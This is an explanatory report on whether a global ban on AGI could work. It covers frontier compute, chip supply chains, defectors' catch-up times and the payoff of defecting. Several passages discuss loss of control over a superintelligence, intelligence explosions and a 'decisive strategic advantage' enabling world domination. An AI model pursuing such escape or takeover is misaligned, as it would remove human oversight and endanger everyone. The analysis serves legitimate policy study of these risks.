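# Is a worldwide agreement to stop AGI realistic, given how many actors would have to cooperate?

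## What would a worldwide ban on AGI have to stop, and who would have to stop?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. Several leading AI companies want to build one or both, and since 2023 a growing number of researchers, politicians and members of the public have called on the world to stop them. They worry about mass unemployment, wars over who gets there first and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Their gravest worry is that people would lose control of a superintelligence and it would kill everyone. Critics often accept some or all of these worries but argue that a stop is impossible because too many governments, companies and individuals would have to agree, and a few refusals would make the agreement fail.

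### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Building one takes chips, data, methods and staff.

The chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. They are specialised and expensive. NVIDIA's H100, one of the most common in mid-2025, cost about $30,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* as an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It reports that the largest data centres that year held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, each drawing about as much power as an American home, and that training one of the strongest models took them months. During training, the chips adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers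 that determine what it does. Pre-training adjusts the weights using an enormous body of text and other data, and post-training then adapts the model to particular kinds of work.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, but chips rarely run at full speed. At half that speed, a thousand H100s would need about three months for a run of that size.

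As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, which is called algorithmic progress. If it cut the compute requirement tenfold, a hundred chips could do in those three months what used to take a thousand, and the chips would cost $3 million instead of $30 million. A ban that covered only chips would therefore become less effective, slowly or quickly, for as long as people kept improving the methods.

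Yudkowsky and Soares guess, from the headcount at the top companies, that hundreds or low thousands of people can improve AI. They admit that a cautious estimate could be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. Their guess dates from 2025 and may already be too narrow because it counts only people. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2025, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If so, a research ban would also have to cover what people do with the models they already have.

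Those models are also hard to take back. A trained model's weights are a file, and running the model takes much less hardware than training it. Some developers release open weights, meaning they publish the file so that anyone can run and modify the model. Even a ban that prevents further training can do very little about a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

An agreement probably couldn't forbid AGI just by name, because nobody agrees on where it begins. In September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of his company's new GPT-6 Astra that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man offered a definition or a test. A treaty that banned "AGI" without defining it would immediately lead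 to a dispute over whether OpenAI had already broken it.

So drafters target the inputs needed to build AGI. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a draft treaty that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restricts research on better algorithms, with the aim of halting progress before anyone has an AGI that could automate AI research. That limit is below the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1, so to be sure of preventing AGI, the treaty would forbid work that was already ordinary in 2025.

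### Ban, pause and pacing

People who argue about "stopping AI" often mean different things. A ban forbids building AGI or superintelligence and has no fixed end date. A pause lasts for a limited time. Pacing only slows development.

The first big public call was for a pause. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, asking all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. The labs did not pause. Yudkowsky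 thought the request far too small and argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that the halt should be indefinite. Looking back in 2026, Amodei thought it premature because people could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of 2023, so it was unclear what the labs would have done with the time.

By October 2025 the main call was for a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. It gives no date for lifting the ban. The institute reported that almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of that month, including eight Nobel laureates and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. A later count was 134,015.

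Yudkowsky and Soares had asked for more in their book, published the month before. Their *Resources for Chapter 13* calls for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time", by which they mean decades. They argue that because nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, preventing superintelligence in practice means stopping all AI research and development. The statement can be read as asking for much less. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi takes it to rule out only actions with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence, which need not affect most current work. A government would have to ask far more of its citizens under the first ban than under the second.

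Pacing is milder than either. Amodei, who proposed it for the whole industry in September 2026, said it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Support for pacing is therefore poor evidence of support for a ban.

### Who can build, who must sign, who must obey

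A worldwide ban on AGI would involve three groups of very different sizes, which the phrase "everyone would have to agree" conflates. The first is the actors able to build AGI, who have the chips, staff and money. The second is those who must sign the agreement, which excludes companies and researchers because only states sign treaties. The third, by far the largest, is those who must obey it, meaning everyone whose conduct it limits.

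A ban may need the signature of a country that has no AGI developers, and it may stop developers in a country that never signs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. Suppose the United States, China and the Netherlands sign a ban, and a fourth country with plenty of money and an ambitious AI company refuses. American and Chinese developers would have to obey, though they signed nothing themselves. The Netherlands would have to sign because of ASML, even if no Dutch company was anywhere near building AGI. The company in the fourth country could use the chips it already had, but it might still fail to build AGI because ASML would not sell the machines to it or to any chipmaker that supplies it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that replacing the supply chain would take over a decade, even for a technologically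 advanced country.

The fourth country in this story is a holdout, meaning a defector that never joined the ban. A cheater is a defector that joined but keeps building in secret. The Netherlands might be an essential party, meaning an actor whose refusal alone would make the ban fail. It has no AGI project to give up, so its importance would come from its power over a supplier.

Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries", but also that the United States and China are the essential stakeholders, whose lead nearly all the others would follow. These claims are compatible because the first is about who must obey the halt and the second is about who must sign at the outset. The proposal therefore doesn't give each of some 190 governments a veto, though it has yet to be shown that two governments could bring the rest along.

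How many must obey also depends on what the ban forbids. If it covers only the last steps towards superintelligence, a few companies have to change their plans. Yudkowsky and Soares want a much broader ban, which they accept means limiting how many advanced AI chips an individual may own and outlawing research. That would also bind university laboratories, wealthy hobbyists and anyone who might post a clever training method online. This group grows every year, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute a dangerous system needs, so more people own enough of it. The number of states that must sign need not grow as fast, since each answers for everyone inside its borders, but each has to do more policing.

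### What "realistic" could mean

Calling a ban realistic could mean that its measures would work if governments adopted them, that governments could come to adopt them, or that the agreement, once in force, would last as long as it had to.

An agreement could meet some of these conditions and fail others. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be "technically sufficient" if governments put it into effect today, but the same abstract says the political will for it does not yet exist. The pause proposed in 2023 was meant to last only six months, so its durability hardly mattered; it failed because nobody adopted it. Conversely, a treaty could have inspections so weak that every state would sign it and no work would stop.

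Whether a ban would last is probably the hardest to judge. A ban with no end date has to outlive the leaders who negotiated it and keep working as technology changes. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the ban's strongest supporters, concede that the job "gets harder every month", as chips spread and better algorithms make it possible to do damage with fewer of them. This is a reason to act soon, but it also means that measures sufficient on the day of signing may not be sufficient ten years later, unless the halt in research holds as well as the limits on chips.

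### The sceptic's argument

Amodei put the case against a ban in a single paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. The formula for powerful AI is simple, he wrote, and if one company does not build it others will, nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Given the economic and military value of the technology and the lack of any meaningful means of enforcement, he could not see how anyone would convince them to stop. Amodei runs a company that a ban would largely put out of business, which is a reason to check the argument with care but not a reason to dismiss it. Spelled out, it has four premises:

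1. Many can build it. The actors able to build AGI are numerous, or soon will be.
2. One is enough. If a single actor builds it, the ban has failed, whether the builder wins a decisive advantage over everyone else or loses control of the system and brings on the catastrophe.
3. Defecting pays. At least one of the actors able to build AGI expects to do better by building than by stopping.
4. Nobody can make all comply. No state or group of states can find and stop every such builder in time.

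By this argument, a ban fails if even one builder is willing to make AGI and beyond the reach of enforcement, however many others comply. Large numbers of potential builders matter because they make such a builder more likely to exist.

Yudkowsky, who now campaigns for a ban, argued for the first two premises in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that the world could not just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work) are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the powerful actors held back together, he thought, they would only buy time, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. The ban is an attempt to bring about that halt.

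Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the other two premises. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that no nation would gain by defecting, because a superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else, and that a leader who understood this would no more build one than start a nuclear war. The sceptic's phrase "one is enough" covers two different fears, that a defector will gain the benefits of superintelligence and that a defector will end the world, and only the first gives a clear-headed government a reason to defect. But governments will act on what they believe the risk to be. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a state which saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, which is much closer to that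 gamble than to certain death. For leaders who are not persuaded, Yudkowsky and Soares fall back on inspections and, as a last resort, military force.

Amodei is less pessimistic about enforcement than his paragraph suggests. Later in the same essay, he recommends slowing the autocracies for several years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, and he says in a note that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". If so, other countries can slow a developer that hasn't agreed to any limits, at least for a while. A ban would need export controls to work for decades, including against the countries that now impose them.

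## How many companies and countries could build AGI, now and in a few years?

About a dozen developers, nearly all in the United States and China, are at or near the frontier of AI. Counting them is the best way to estimate how many could build AGI, since nobody knows exactly what building it would take. The high cost of building a frontier model keeps the number small today, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability is falling fast. A ban would therefore have to stop about a dozen developers at first and probably many more later.

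### Developers at the frontier

According to the research group Epoch AI, five American developers probably have the most compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives rough estimates of how much each had at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that could do the same arithmetic as a developer's AI chips of all kinds.

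| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | perhaps just under 2 million |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | probably less than OpenAI |
| All Chinese companies together | about 2 million |

The Chinese total follows from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, making up roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

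The five American developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, served smaller developers or did scientific work. Microsoft or Amazon might also belong in the table, but Epoch AI knows little about their in-house projects. Compute also changes hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI.

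Epoch AI counts six leading AI firms in China, whose AI revenue is about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined. Together with the five American developers, that makes eleven companies, or thirteen if Microsoft and Amazon are included. The United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg that draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026.

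The chips are a little more spread out. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The other 18 per cent or so is spread across many countries, and some of it belongs to American companies with data centres abroad. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone has about a quarter. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese companies is just over 5 per cent, because it leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign data centres they rent.

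Skilled people are harder to count than chips. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that hundreds or low thousands of people can improve AI. Fewer must be able to lead a frontier training run from start to finish. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. These companies must therefore employ well over a thousand people, but this is a weak check on the guess because many of the signatories may never have trained a large model. It seems reasonable to guess that a few hundred people could lead a run, and anyone who broke the agreement would need only a handful of them.

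### What a frontier training run costs

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. AI companies usually keep such figures secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The figure includes post-training, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

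A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 25 times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1. It would take about 25,000 H100s three months at half their peak speed. Buying those chips would cost $750 million, and renting them for the run at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $110 million.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. In theory, that is enough for 800 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, and China's 2 million would be enough for 80. But most of these chips are in use for other work, and a training run needs chips with very fast connections between them. Even so, a shortage of chips can't be the only reason there are just about a dozen frontier developers. Methods, data, experienced staff and money for everything besides the final run must also matter a great deal. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between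 July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $2 an hour, that would pay for about 90 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but presumably most of it went on serving customers and on experiments.

A newcomer would probably have to spend more than $110 million. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so another developer might need more compute for the same result. McCandlish was also speaking of most models, and the strongest may be exceptions. Vladimir_Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, pointed out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He worked through a hypothetical case in which Fable used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 75,000 H100s three months. That is still less than 1 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

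If companies keep racing, building the most advanced AI will get more expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts of power. Very few companies or states could afford one. The leading companies may also leave little compute for others. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent of the world's compute and kept quadrupling theirs every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years.

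So the number of developers at the frontier could shrink while the number able to match today's best models grows. The second number matters more under a ban, because the leaders would have stopped and a defector would only have to pass the point where they stopped.

### The suppliers they all depend on

Almost every frontier developer relies on the same few manufacturers for its AI chips. NVIDIA designs the chips that provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The other leading American designers are AMD, Google and Amazon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, for almost every leading AI chip in the world. It needs ASML's lithography machines to make the most advanced ones.

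The logic die needs fast memory beside it, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Only three companies supply HBM in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then packages the logic and memory together on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

That makes nine companies, based in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A newcomer would have trouble buying from them even without a ban. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that the four American designers used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. The three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

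Some of these bottlenecks would be easier for governments to use than others. The four designers took only about 11 per cent of the most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and personal computers need them too, so cutting off those wafers would hurt the whole electronics industry. HBM and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI, so cutting off HBM would hurt little else.

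These companies control how fast the world's stock of chips grows, but they can't take back what they have sold. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will sell chips equivalent to 23 million H100s in 2026, more than the whole industry had sold in total by the end of 2025. Each year of delay in signing a ban would leave its inspectors with far more chips to track.

### China's own chips

China is the only country seriously trying to replace this supply chain, and so far it is well behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Together, they would have as much computing power as 880,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's output. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022.

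Even that output depends heavily on foreign parts. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. ASML is not allowed to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and Chinese equivalents probably won't be ready until after 2030. Memory is the tightest constraint for now. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of NVIDIA's.

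American chip sales would increase China's AI compute much faster than Huawei could. The United States had long restricted exports of its better chips, but in April 2026 NVIDIA was preparing to sell China its H200. If NVIDIA sold three million of them in a year, China would get more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

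Comparisons with NVIDIA show that China would probably lose a long race to build the largest data centres. They are much less useful for judging whether China could defy a ban, since a defector doesn't need to match NVIDIA's output. On paper, Huawei's chips from 2026 alone could do about 35 three-month training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Even one per cent of NVIDIA's 2026 output would be enough for nine. Huawei's chips would do worse in practice, because their software is less mature and many have slow memory, but they could fall well short of nine runs and still complete one.

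At least one Chinese company, Meituan (best known for food delivery), says it has already trained a model with a trillion parameters, or weights, on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If each chip was half as fast as an H100, the cluster would match the 25,000 H100s in the example of a 10²⁶ run. China could therefore probably train a model near today's frontier even if every foreign supplier cut it off. No other country outside the supply chain has anything comparable.

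### How soon others would catch up

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next closest actor would probably catch up in "a couple of years". They cite a source for these figures instead of deriving them. They also say it is unclear how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. Their figures therefore cover only the time a follower would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped, and going beyond that point would take longer.

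The evidence from 2026 fits the six months fairly well. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in research and development at a few months. He thinks this lead matters less than America's AI compute, which is about nine times China's. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so the lead could widen if both sides kept going. If the United States stopped alone, its chips would no longer help it stay ahead.

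However, a gap measured during a race may not predict how fast the follower would advance once the leader stopped. China's developers learn a lot from American ones, partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that an American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

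If the American official is right, a Chinese company might still catch up in six months, because it could keep learning from existing models. After that, it would have nobody left to copy and would probably slow down. Six months would then be too short an estimate for reaching AGI.

The estimate of a couple of years for a third country is harder to check, because no country is clearly in third place. Chips probably wouldn't be the main obstacle. If 18 per cent of the world's AI compute was outside the United States and China at the end of 2025, that was 3.6 million H100-equivalents, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 25,000. The country would still have to get control of enough chips in one place, recruit people who had trained large models, and rediscover the methods that leading companies have kept secret. Two years is a guess, but it seems plausible for a rich and determined state.

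### Yudkowsky's argument about weaker and weaker actors

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* claims that restraint only buys time unless progress halts completely worldwide. The claim still applies if a second or third country also holds back, because as chips and algorithms improve, actors with a smaller and smaller fraction of the world's computing power become able to build AGI.

A simple formula shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a defector has 1/R of the compute that went into today's best model, and better methods divide the compute requirement by g every year. The defector can match today's best model after

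t = log R / log g years.

The best-known recent estimate of g is about 6. A defector with 1 per cent of the leader's compute has R = 100, so it would need log 100 / log 6 ≈ 2.6 years. If the leader's run took 10²⁶ FLOP on 25,000 H100s, the defector would need only 250, which a medium-sized company could afford at $7.5 million.

Better hardware would shorten the wait a little. AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so a defector with a fixed annual budget could rent 30 per cent more compute every year. The combined improvement would be 7.8 times a year (6 × 1.3), which would cut the wait to about 2.2 years.

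Matching today's best model may not be enough to build AGI. If AGI needs the equivalent of 100 times the compute of today's best model, R rises from 100 to 10,000 and the wait doubles to 5.1 years. The wait grows with the logarithm of R, so each factor of ten in difficulty, or each tenfold cut in the defector's compute, adds only about 15 months.

Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore follows if g stays well above 1 and the defector can use the improved methods. A ban that limited chips but not research would fail within a few years. Whether a broader ban would do much better depends on the value of g now and after most of the world had stopped.

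### How fast methods improve

The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). According to Epoch AI, researchers make this kind of estimate by first measuring how the capability of the best models has risen over time. They then use data on the compute that went into each model to estimate statistically how much of the rise came from bigger training runs and how much from better software.

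The weak point of the sixfold figure is the compute data, which companies rarely publish and outsiders have to guess. If outsiders overestimated compute by the same factor for every model, the trend, and therefore the sixfold figure, would hardly change. If they overestimated it by more for the newest models, training runs have grown less than they thought, so better methods must explain more of the progress and the true figure is above six. Anthropic's disclosure makes this second case plausible.

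Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He can see figures that outsiders can't, though he is describing one developer. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

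Careful data preparation can also help smaller developers make up for some of their shortage of chips. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of training data alone. These results don't show that the two models have similar general ability, since small models often do better on tests than at unfamiliar work.

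The price of running a model is also falling, possibly faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

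These figures measure the fall in the cost of running models, not training them, so they don't belong in the formula for g. They matter because a defector could use existing models as researchers. If running a model costs a thirteenth as much next year, the same chips can do thirteen times as much of that work, although the defector will still need chips to test the resulting ideas.

### Why a ban might slow the defectors down

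The sixfold yearly improvement in methods comes from the whole field working at full speed, with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. A ban that most of the world obeyed would stop most of that work, so a small defector would have to improve the methods itself.

Researchers need compute to find better methods as well as to use them. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it simply: researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

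software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Suppose a defector somehow had as much research labour as the whole field has today but only 1 per cent of its research compute. The formula multiplies the rate of progress by 0.01^0.45, or about 0.13, so the defector would progress at about an eighth of today's speed. A sixfold gain that takes one year at today's speed would take eight, which is only about 25 per cent a year. The defector would need about 20 years to match today's best model, up from 2.6.

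The table shows how the wait depends on the speed of progress and on the size of the defector's training run.

| How fast methods improve | 10% of the leader's compute | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Twofold a year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 25 per cent a year | about 10 years | about 20 years | about 30 years |

Labour matters a great deal too. With a tenth of the field's labour and 1 per cent of its research compute, the defector would need more than 70 years. If existing AI models gave it ten times the field's present labour, it would need about six. Nobody has tested the formula with so little compute, and other things would change over a long period, so these numbers are only illustrations. Still, they show that banning research as well as chips could make a ban last several decades instead of three years.

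Many of the best methods also work only at a large scale. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model processes each piece of text. In his example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A small defector would gain less from such a method than a large company does. It would also have trouble discovering the method, because a small experiment might show little benefit.

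Davidson thinks scale-dependence only slightly slows progress at the leading AI companies, given how he guesses they measure it. These companies have enough chips to keep testing methods on a large scale. A defector with a few hundred chips doesn't, so scale-dependence may slow its progress much more.

Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest against a partial halt. If the leading actors stop training the largest models but university and company researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, weaker actors will build AGI within a few years. That could take decades longer if the leading actors also stop the research and the production of chips. He required progress to stop completely, but slowing it to an eighth of its present speed would already make a large difference.

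### How copying could shorten the wait

All these calculations assume that the defector has to train its own model from scratch. It may be able to start from somebody else's.

A defector's easiest route is to start from a model with open weights, which lets it skip pre-training and spend its chips on post-training. The best open model that fits on a single consumer graphics chip has been a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI published, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who downloads the model benefits from that training run without having to repeat it. A ban can stop companies from publishing more models, but defectors will start from something at least as good as the best open model available when the ban begins.

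Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, would remain possible if existing models stayed in service. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose keeps today's safe AI applications available, partly because a ban that removed them would be much harder to accept. A defector could pose as an ordinary customer to collect a strong model's answers. Training on them would help it catch up with that model but probably not go far beyond it, and once companies had stopped training stronger models, it would have no better model to copy.

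Theft would be the fastest way to catch up. A defector who copied the weights of a company's best model, which might be unreleased, would draw level with that company at once, whatever the values of R and g. Running the model would take far less compute than training it did, and the defector could use copies of it to help develop the next one. If a ban came into force after a company had trained an AI able to do most AI research, the ban would then depend on how well that company had protected the model's weights.

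## What would a small group gain by refusing to stop?

A country with 1 per cent of the world's AI chips could gain far more than 1 per cent of the benefits of AGI by refusing to stop, because if everyone else had stopped, it might be the only country to have AGI. Countries that refuse to join fishing or climate agreements gain roughly in proportion to their share of the world's fishing or emissions. A country with 1 per cent of the world's fishing fleet that doubles its catch takes an extra 1 per cent or so of the world's fish, and a country that emits 1 per cent of the world's carbon saves only the cost of cutting that 1 per cent.

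A country that breaks a fishing agreement also gains less over time, as the blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) points out. Nobody profits once the sea is overfished, other countries can retaliate every season, and everyone can see the fish disappearing. But AGI doesn't run out with use, whoever builds it first may extend their lead, and rivals can't easily see how large that lead is.

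### Profit, weapons and self-improvement

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. One per cent of the lower figure is $171 billion a year, more than 200 times the price of the 25,000 H100 chips that could train a model near today's frontier. But profit is probably the easiest gain for other countries to block, because a defector would need customers and the countries that had joined the ban could refuse to buy from it.

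A military advantage doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to trade. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes two conditions for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Military power would have to jump so suddenly that rivals had no time to respond. The owner would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that rivals could no longer credibly threaten to strike back. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could do this by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

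The main reason to expect a sudden jump is that AI could speed up its own improvement. AI systems that do AI research would build better AI researchers, which would build better ones still, in a process called an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. At ten times the speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

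In the extreme case, a small group that refused to stop could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough "to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat the possibility of such an advantage as essential to the case for racing. Without it, no lead settles the race, and the losers may catch up in time.

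### Why the winner might not take all

An invention can change the balance of power only after procurement and production. A superintelligence might design an excellent missile defence in a week, but its owner would need factories, materials and workers to build it. A small country would have few of these, and few chips for its AI researchers to run experiments on.

The countries that stopped could also start building again once they learned of the defector's project. Unless the ban had destroyed their chips, they would still own most of the world's supply. They might steal the project's results as well. Katzke and Futerman expect that if AI improved military power only gradually, other states would keep up with their own projects.

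Others could act before the defector had secured its lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that if a state races to superintelligence, its rivals can keep pace if they can spy on the project, and may attack if they can't. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that rivals would attack. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to start a war with a nuclear-armed country over computer research that looked harmless. But that hesitation protects China and the United States much better than it would protect a small state without nuclear weapons.

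Nuclear deterrence may survive too. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures a nuclear state could take.

A small defector seems unlikely to achieve world domination. It would need a very fast intelligence explosion on few chips, and then enough time and industrial capacity to use the results before anyone intervened. But it could still gain a great deal, and leaders will act on the gains they expect, even if they overestimate them.

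### When defecting pays

A simple formula shows how a party might weigh the prize against the danger. Suppose that stopping is worth 0 to it, building AGI successfully is worth V, and losing control of the AGI costs L. If r is the probability of losing control, defecting is worth

(1 − r)V − rL.

This is more than 0, so defecting pays, when

r < V/(V + L).

With V = 10 and L = 90, the break-even risk is 10 per cent. A party that believes the risk is 2 per cent expects defecting to be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8, so it builds. A party that believes the risk is 20 per cent expects it to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so it stops. The two parties could have the same values and chips and differ only in how dangerous they think AGI is.

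The chance that the project builds nothing matters much less, because a failed attempt costs money but otherwise leaves the defector about where it would have been if it had stopped.

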